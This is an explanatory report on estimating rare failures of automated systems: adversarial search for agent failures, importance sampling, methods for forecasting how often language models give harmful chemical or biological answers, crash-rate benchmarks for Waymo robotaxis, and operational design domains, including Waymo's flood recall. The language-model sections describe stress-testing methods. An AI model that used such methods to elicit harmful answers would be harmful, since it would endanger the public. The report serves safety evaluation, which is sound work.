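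Arief and colleagues warn of "local confidence", in which a tester becomes sure of results that hold only for the environments the method happened to select. Their own model has a related weakness. It multiplies a factor for the route by a factor for the time of day, which leaves 24 numbers to estimate instead of 128. If one route became dangerous only at night and the others did not, it would not fit this pattern, and the model would probably understate its danger.

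### Searching for failures

In *adversarial search*, a program looks for the circumstances in which a system does worst, usually in a simulator. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried this on two kinds of software agent in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated human body standing from various starting poses and failed if the body fell.

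Good agents fail too rarely for a program to learn what their failures have in common. The typical humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 attempts and then fell only about once in 110,000. Uesato and colleagues solved this by training a neural network on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The network predicted the chance of failure for any track or starting pose. The search then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

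| Typical agent | Attempts to find one failure, random testing | Attempts, guided search | Time, random testing | Time, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Random testing would have needed more attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall than it took to train the humanoid. Random testing was also poor at comparing agents. Of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never fell during the random test, so an evaluator would have had to choose among them at random. The guided method picked an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

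The researchers also tried replaying the situations in which an agent had failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to cope with all the poses it had failed from in training and still fell from others. A company that tests each software update only against its past crashes could be misled in the same way.

Ruderman and colleagues' maze study, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2019, used a more direct search. The program looked for mazes that lowered the agent's expected reward, without first learning to predict failures (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, 2019). It found mazes where the agent had a high chance of failing, which random sampling almost never produced. Agents kept failing in these mazes after many of the walls were removed, so the mazes were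 not simply too hard. Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over to other agents, even ones with very different architectures. If driving software behaves similarly, competing self-driving taxi services in a city could all fail in the same places.

### From failures to probabilities

A search can find situations so rare that no customer will ever encounter them. *Importance sampling* lets an evaluator test mostly in dangerous situations and still estimate how often failures will happen in real use. The evaluator weights each failure by how common its situation is in real use divided by how common it was in the test.

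Suppose a simulator runs the invented system for 200 million miles, half of them on flood-prone roads. Each death on those roads has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each death on an ordinary road has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The expected numbers of deaths are 20 and 0.2, which gives

(20 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.98) / 200 million miles = 0.398 per 100 million miles

This is the correct average, but any single test will probably include no deaths on ordinary roads, and its estimate will then be about 0.2. One such death would raise the estimate to about 1.2 because of its large weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the general problem under-coverage. When a test rarely samples the failures that matter in real use, either a few huge weights dominate the estimate or the estimate leaves those failures out.

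Uesato and colleagues also used their failure predictor for importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 attempts instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every important way of failing.

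For language models, the rare event may be an unusual answer to an ordinary prompt. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations, and sample answers from it. To estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one that rare. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack, and it relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

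The unsafe version also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. A comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method that mixes two models, gives an example. If the second model always uses the insult "numbskull", mixing it in doesn't help measure how often the first would say "buffoon", and the estimated rate of insults comes out too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards half-written answers that look likely to become harmful.

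Other methods search over prompts instead of answers. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over prompts often finds no trigger for the rarest behaviours and returns an estimate of zero. An evaluator could easily mistake this failed search for evidence of safety.

### Simulated worlds and unfamiliar layouts

Simulators let evaluators run dangerous tests without hurting anyone, and repeat them with small changes. Evaluators can also keep some simulated environments out of training and test the system there afterwards. Kenton and colleagues did this and found that their agents walked into lava on new grids, even though the agents had seen lava in training and only the layout had changed.

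Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies on the grids. One averaged the judgements of nine separately trained agents, and the other used a classifier to block moves that looked catastrophic. Both reduced catastrophes. But when trained on more than 100 grids, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than those without one, possibly because the blocker was too cautious.

The researchers then moved to a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents on each of four sets, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. This time, combining the agents' decisions did not significantly reduce falls into the lava. On the grids, the fatal move came one step before the catastrophe, but a jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land, and the player can't change course in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford group behind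 the study, suspects that combining decisions at every step also produced incoherent sequences of moves.

Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a fall one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when they had trained on more levels, or when the prediction had to cover the next ten steps. A warning in mid-jump is too late to help the player, but an evaluator could still log where copies of a system disagree and test those places more thoroughly.

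### Extrapolating from near misses and small samples

Near misses are much more common than deaths, so their rates can be estimated sooner. Arief and colleagues counted an event as risky if another road user was within ten feet and getting closer. If the invented system had 10,000 near misses for every death, it would have about three near misses in 1,500 miles on flood-prone roads. But the ratio of near misses to deaths is unlikely to be the same everywhere. A car on a crowded street may pass within ten feet of other road users all day without hurting anyone. A car that misjudges the depth of a flood may drive in without having had any near misses.

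Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. They estimate the probability p of the harmful behaviour for each prompt in a small test, then convert the ten highest values of p to scores, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these scores will often lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line from 1 prompt in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 predicts p for the worst prompt in a deployment 100 times larger than the test.

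They tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts in the sample instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. Angell and colleagues later applied their own estimates, which count any harmful answer, to 7,725 reworded requests. They found that they could use 30% of the requests to reliably forecast the highest risk among the rest.

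Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as later prompts, and they did not test what happens when the distribution changes. Even if it doesn't, a small sample can miss a whole type of failure. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that Jones and colleagues' method tends to overestimate failure rates, which is the safer mistake, but can underestimate them when the test set lacks a rare type of input that fails often. A random sample of 100 one-mile stretches of the invented territory has a 37% chance of including no flood-prone road, in which case no curve fitted to the sample can predict the flooding. If flood-prone roads make up only 0.1% of miles, the chance is 90%.

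### Districts that look dangerous by chance

An evaluator who looks at many environments will also find dangers that aren't real. Suppose a city has 100 equally safe districts, each averaging one serious crash a year. In a given year, about 37 will have none by chance, and the worst will typically have about four. A district chosen in advance has only a 2% chance of four or more crashes, so four there would look alarming. But there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 100 districts will have four or more.

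The evaluator could demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the city below 5%, the evaluator would have to ignore every district with fewer than seven crashes. A district whose true crash rate was three times the average would reach seven crashes in only about 3% of years.

*Partial pooling* is a less drastic solution. It moves each local estimate towards the average, and moves it furthest where there is least data. A common version for counts is

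pooled rate = (k + y) / (k + E)

where y is the number of crashes in the district, E is the number it would expect at the average rate, and the result is a multiple of that rate. The constant k says how much weight the average gets. The evaluator estimates it from how much the districts differ. If all of them were equally safe and E were 1, the variance of the counts would be about 1. A variance of 1.25 would suggest some real differences, and gives k = 4.

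| Crashes observed | Crashes expected at the average rate | Raw rate (multiple of average) | Pooled rate, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.5 |

Four crashes where one was expected is weak evidence of a high crash rate, so the estimated ratio of actual to expected crashes falls from 4 to 1.6. Forty crashes where ten were expected is the same ratio but much stronger evidence, so the estimate stays above 3.

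Medical researchers use partial pooling when they compare a treatment's effects across groups of patients. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which pooling substantially lowered the mean squared error across subgroups. But this error is an average over groups, so a method can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about one group.

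The last row of the table shows how that can happen. Suppose the district is 20 times as dangerous as the average, but the system has driven there so little that only 0.1 crashes would be expected at the average rate. It has had two, the number expected at the district's true rate. Partial pooling reduces the estimate from 20 times the average to 1.5 times, and the district no longer stands out. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) concludes that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own data are noisy and its true value is close to the centre towards which the estimates move. A dangerous outlier with little data meets only the first condition, because its true value is far from the centre.

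The formula goes wrong here because it assumes that the true rates cluster around the average. An evaluator can instead assume that 1% of districts are 20 times as dangerous as the others. Two crashes are about 60 times as likely in one of these dangerous districts as in an ordinary one, so they raise the probability that this district is dangerous from 1% to about 38%. Its estimated rate is then about 8 times the ordinary one. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes two methods that also reduce the error. One pools less when the groups differ a lot, and the other pools only within clusters of similar groups. An evaluator could reasonably use the second to pool flood-prone districts with each other.

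A 38% probability of extreme danger may be enough reason to act. In *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, a group of patients qualifies for treatment only if a sufficient benefit is highly probable. When danger is suspected, the burden could reasonably be on showing that the system is safe, since suspending service in one district for a month does little harm compared with a series of deaths.

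### Environments that nobody listed

Stratified testing and partial pooling both start from a list of environments, and adversarial search is limited to whatever the simulator can vary. Uesato and colleagues tested driving agents on tracks of many shapes but counted only hitting a wall as failure, so their search could not have found an agent that ran over pedestrians. Their predictor also depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the most capable AI systems have too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so searching for failures can't establish that such a system will never behave catastrophically.

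Random driving on real roads is slow, but it reaches environments that nobody thought of as often as customers do. It can also give a rough idea of how much remains unseen. According to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, if 1% of logged trips involved a kind of situation that appears only once in the log, about 1% of future trips will involve a kind that has never appeared. The estimate doesn't show what those situations are or how dangerous they will be, and it misses differences that the log doesn't record, such as standing water on a road.

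## How robotaxi crash rates differ between cities

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have driven enough miles on American streets for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, at least within individual cities. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Since 2021, a federal order has required robotaxi operators to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but not their mileage, which is also needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

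### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. These figures, announced on September 24, were still the latest in late November.

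| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference, injury crashes | Difference, airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −90% |
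| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −92% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −82% |

The injury crash rate of human drivers varies more than threefold between these five cities, while Waymo's varies much less. If Waymo's true rate were the same in all five, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as Waymo's about 18% of the time. How much lower Waymo's rate is than the human rate therefore depends largely on how often local human drivers crash. Waymo's injury rate is lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction relative to human drivers is smaller because human drivers in Phoenix have far fewer injury crashes.

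The overall figure also depends heavily on San Francisco, which has 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73% instead of 82%.

Serious injuries are too rare for a reliable comparison in every city. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because none of the three happened there, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over the same miles, with a 15% chance of having none.

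### An independent study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi companies had to report far more minor incidents than human drivers do. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

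The researchers read descriptions of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

The results by city are below. The last column is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, treating the human rate as exact.

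| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% above. If its true rate in Austin were the same as in the other three cities, it would have had about a 15% chance of two or more crashes. IIHS notes in its press release that the sample was relatively small. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to attribute to chance, because its interval doesn't overlap with the one for Phoenix.

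### How much human risk varies

A comparison with the national average would be misleading because human risk varies widely by place. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) notes that deaths per mile differ 3.4-fold between American states. The differences between cities are larger. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) found that, among the 50 most populous urban areas, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A robotaxi with half the fatal crash rate of Memphis drivers would still have nearly four times the rate of Boston drivers.

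Crash rates also vary with road type and time of day. In the same study, the fatal crash rate was on average 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways, and 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than during the day on weekdays. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues report in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that Atlanta had 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles, compared with 0.7 in Phoenix.

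### How researchers build a human benchmark

A *benchmark* is an estimate of the baseline, which here is how often human drivers would crash if they drove where the robotaxis drive. Waymo's researchers developed most of the methods behind the company's benchmarks, but the methods use public crash and mileage records, and Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat the calculations.

The first step in comparing robotaxis with human drivers is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if an analyst compared it with one crash per 200 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022,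 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The next step is to match road and vehicle types. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) left out freeways, heavy vehicles and motorcycles because the robotaxi services it studied used only passenger cars on surface streets.

Researchers then correct for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so researchers divide the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The correction is much less certain for crashes that only damage property. One estimate is that 60% of them go unreported, and another is 84%. The first multiplies the recorded number by 2.5 and the second by more than 6, so a comparison that includes these crashes depends heavily on which estimate the analyst uses.

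Without the correction for underreporting, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%, and its reduction in Los Angeles from 65% to 49%. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place, so a single national correction could distort comparisons between cities. The company doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

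The last step is to account for where the robotaxis drive within a city. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen et al., 2024) recalculates the human crash rate so that each part of a county counts in proportion to Waymo's miles there. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. If a taxi service does half its driving downtown, the human rate it should be compared with is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, or 32% higher.

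Chen and colleagues used data from over 20 million miles of Waymo's driving and found that, depending on the severity of the crash, this adjustment raised the benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The adjustment favours Waymo in most cases, but it doesn't explain the company's results. Even if it raised San Francisco's injury benchmark by the full 47%, removing it would change Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there only from 90% to 85%.

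The human crash rate used as a robotaxi service's benchmark can change as the service grows. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a San Francisco service that began testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the service drove more in dense districts, and its benchmark rose to over 30% above the county average. Using a fixed county benchmark would have overstated the service's safety at first and understated it later.

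Waymo's benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Chen and colleagues could adjust for this only in San Francisco, where it changed the benchmark by between −2% and +16%. The benchmark also includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this fair for comparing robotaxis with how people actually drive, but not with how well people could drive.

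### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty, so some of their crashes injure no one only because nobody was in the car. In the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, about half of the Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers crashes from all robotaxi operators. In one of its samples, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% among occupied robotaxis, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers.

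Counting only occupied cars raises the injury rate in Jang's sample. If it raised Waymo's rate by the same proportion, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because the sample ends in 2024 and includes other companies. In Los Angeles, the city with the smallest reduction, making the same adjustment and removing the correction for unreported crashes would shrink the reduction from 65% to about 21%. That is probably too pessimistic, because many injury crashes involving human drivers do go unreported. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes in Los Angeles are 77% below the benchmark.

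Having fewer people in cars is arguably a benefit, since fewer people get hurt. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel out this benefit by adding traffic.

### Why the two sources disagree

For Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS study found 4% more police-reportable crashes. The results differ mainly because Waymo's current figure covers 38 times as many miles as the study, which used 555,000 miles from Waymo's first year there.

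The two sources also count different crashes and use different benchmarks. Most police-reportable crashes cause no injuries, and the study recorded no injury crashes for Waymo in Austin, where the expected number for human drivers was 0.8. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes or adjust for where Waymo drove.

The larger sample is much better evidence about Austin. Waymo's published rates imply about 11 injury crashes there, compared with 68 for human drivers, a reduction of 84% (95% interval: 71% to 92%). The study's interval for Austin is wide enough to include that reduction, so the two results are compatible.

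In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its best result in any city, while the IIHS study found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, the smallest reduction of any city except Austin. The gap is partly due to the type of crash counted, since the study found a 76% reduction when counting only injury crashes.

The human benchmarks also differ, with the study using a human injury rate for San Francisco of 1.28 crashes per million miles and Waymo using 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes and the largest adjustment that Chen and colleagues found would together explain a factor of about 2.2. The rest may come from errors in the mileage data or from the choice of area, because the study's benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo did not operate at the time. Teoh and colleagues note that official estimates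 of human driving in San Francisco and Phoenix changed dramatically in 2024. Even compared with the study's lower benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be about half the human rate.

### Dangers that a city average can hide

City figures can reveal a system that crashes more than human drivers across a whole city, if it has driven enough there. They are much less useful for finding a danger limited to a small part of its driving. Suppose the invented system from earlier operates in three cities, where flood-prone roads make up 0%, 1% and 2% of its miles. Its death rate would be 80% below the human rate in the first city, 60% below in the second and 40% below in the third. An evaluator could easily mistake this for ordinary variation between cities, although the system is 20 times as deadly as human drivers on flood-prone roads.

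Waymo publishes its miles for much smaller areas than cities, but its roughly 180 injury crashes are too few to measure the risk in each area. Dividing the crashes by type is more informative:

| Injury crashes, all cities | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
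| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit others from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, so in most of these crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo car. They also found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is another false alarm from a small sample, since Waymo had only three such crashes.

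The study in *Nature Communications* that found automated cars more accident-prone than human-driven ones when turning included driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. Jang looked only at driverless operation and found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for robotaxis as for human drivers. A smaller share doesn't prove a lower rate, but Waymo's record at intersections suggests that turning is not a general weakness of its cars.

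Waymo's benchmarks still leave out freeways, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Its results on surface streets may not carry over to freeways. Rear-end collisions and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, are among the most common types of fatal freeway crash, and they are the types in which Waymo's reduction in injuries on surface streets is smallest. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* warns more generally that a good record in minor crashes may not predict one in severe crashes.

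Some failures don't appear in crash rates. Waymo has its lowest injury rate in Austin, where its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the company also issued two recalls within about a month, because its cars could drive onto flooded roads and into closed freeway construction zones. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told the industry there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services, including by blocking ambulances. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, crash databases won't include the death.

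### Whether the gain carries over to new cities

There is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's low injury rate would carry over to cities similar to its current five. The rate is well below the human benchmark in all five, despite their different streets and traffic. In Atlanta, the most recent addition, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes over the first 5.4 million miles, and the figure was 87% after 8.6 million. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the consistency between cities supports Waymo's conclusions.

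The reduction in injury crashes has also lasted as the service has grown. Waymo reported 79% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks over its first 56.7 million miles (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025). The reduction is now 82% over nearly five times that distance.

Five cities are a small sample, however. If they were chosen at random from all the cities Waymo might enter, their results would imply a 95% chance that the reduction in injury crashes in the next city would be between 7% and 96%. This calculation assumes that the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It suggests that Waymo would probably have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in a sixth city, though perhaps only slightly fewer.

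Waymo chose the five cities, so they are not a random sample, and none gets much snow. Waymo opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas in August 2026, but neither city is in its safety comparison yet. Denver, where the company was preparing to start driverless operations in July, will be a harder test because of its winters. Waymo also plans to operate in London and Singapore, where its cars will have to drive on the left.

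Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. They counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate because they had no comparable mileage data. They recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report its miles by month and location.

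## Operational design domains: limiting where and when a system runs

An operator that knows where its system is dangerous can avoid running it there. For automated vehicles, engineers do this by defining an operational design domain (ODD). Waymo narrowed its operating limits several times in 2026, after its cars drove into flood water and freeway construction zones. The recall reports suggest that keeping a car within its limits is much harder than defining them.

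### What an ODD is

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, quotes the 2018 edition, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include geography, weather, time of day and traffic. Because the definition applies to single features, one car can have several ODDs.

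Standardland's *ODD*, an entry in a dictionary of standards, gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The other is a driverless vehicle that runs only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers how to write an ODD. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as road types, junctions and temporary structures), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). A definition can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another one, and the boundaries should be objective. "No driving in heavy rain" is a poor limit because people disagree about what counts as heavy. A dispatcher could check a rule such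 as "no roads with a speed limit above 35 mph when more than 10 millimetres of rain fall in an hour".

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument from the developer, backed by evidence, that the product is safe. The argument has to cover the ODD.

An ODD describes the conditions engineers designed a system to handle, but they may not have succeeded, so a car can be well inside its ODD and still be dangerous.

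### What an ODD is not

People often use "ODD" loosely for the area on a company's map, or for the conditions in which it has tested its cars. ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the conditions a car may meet where a company deploys it, and from the conditions around the car at a given moment. The table uses an invented taxi service in a coastal city as an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
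| Operational design domain | Conditions the engineers designed for | Mapped streets up to 45 mph, rain, no standing water |
| Service area | Part of the map where customers can book a ride | The whole city |
| Target operational domain | Conditions a car may meet in deployment | The whole city, including streets that flood in winter |
| Current operational domain | Conditions around one car now | A 40 mph road with water across one lane |
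| Tested conditions | Conditions in which somebody has checked the system | Dry streets and drizzle |

A car on a flooded street in the service area is still inside the map boundary but has left its ODD. ISO notes that, in practice, no ODD definition covers everything that can occur in the target domain, so the car needs fallback manoeuvres for when it leaves its ODD.

The difference between the ODD and the tested conditions is easier to overlook, because a car in untested conditions may still be within its ODD. The invented company designed its cars for rain but has tested them only in drizzle. ISO requires developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. It also calls for tests outside the ODD, to make sure nobody can misuse the system there.

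### Describing, detecting and stopping

Under the University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer can't demonstrate this, the guidance suggests restricting the conditions further.

The operator has to describe the limits, detect when a car is about to cross one, and get the car to safety. ISO 34503 helps mainly with the description, and its scope explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring the conditions. Reaching a safe state is harder for a robotaxi than for a car with someone at the wheel. York's guidance allows the vehicle to hand control back to a human driver, but an empty taxi has no driver, so it usually has to stop somewhere.

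A rough calculation shows how the tasks combine. Suppose conditions cross a limit on 1 trip in 10,000, the car notices 95% of these crossings in time, and 98% of the resulting stops are safe. In a million trips there are then 100 crossings. The car misses 5 of them and makes about 2 unsafe stops, so about 7 trips go wrong. Raising detection to 99% would reduce that to about 3, while making every stop safe would reduce it only to 5. If the dispatcher used a good forecast to refuse half of the trips on which a crossing would have occurred, the total would halve with no change to the car.

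### The flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the incident in its defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to the report, the cars tend to slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, which can lead to loss of control.

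The car's sensors detected the water before the car entered it. The software then failed by slowing the car instead of stopping it. Better sensors alone would probably not have prevented the incident.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owns them all, so there were no customers to notify and no cars to bring to a garage. On the day of the incident, the company used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop them from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later.

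This interim remedy narrowed the operating limits without repairing the software. It made a car less likely to reach a flooded road, but Waymo did not describe any change in what a car would do if it reached one. In a May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, noted that the final remedy was still under development, and it required Waymo to file an amended report describing that remedy.

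### The November storm

Heavy rain tested these limits on November 18, when it flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of incidents, Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet. By the time it paused the service at about 11 a.m., two cars were stuck in San Francisco. One was holding up traffic at Oak and Cole Streets, and the other had broken down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

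*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a street where water was spouting from manhole covers and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes still passable, and made the traffic jam worse. *Waymo Pauses Service In San Francisco After Robotaxis Get Stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several other robotaxis also caused jams.

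Stopping on Oak Street was better for anyone inside the car than driving into the water, as the car in San Antonio had done, but it made the flooded street nearly impassable for everyone else, possibly including ambulances. "Safe state" usually refers to the car, but an evaluator should also count the harm a stopped car does to other people.

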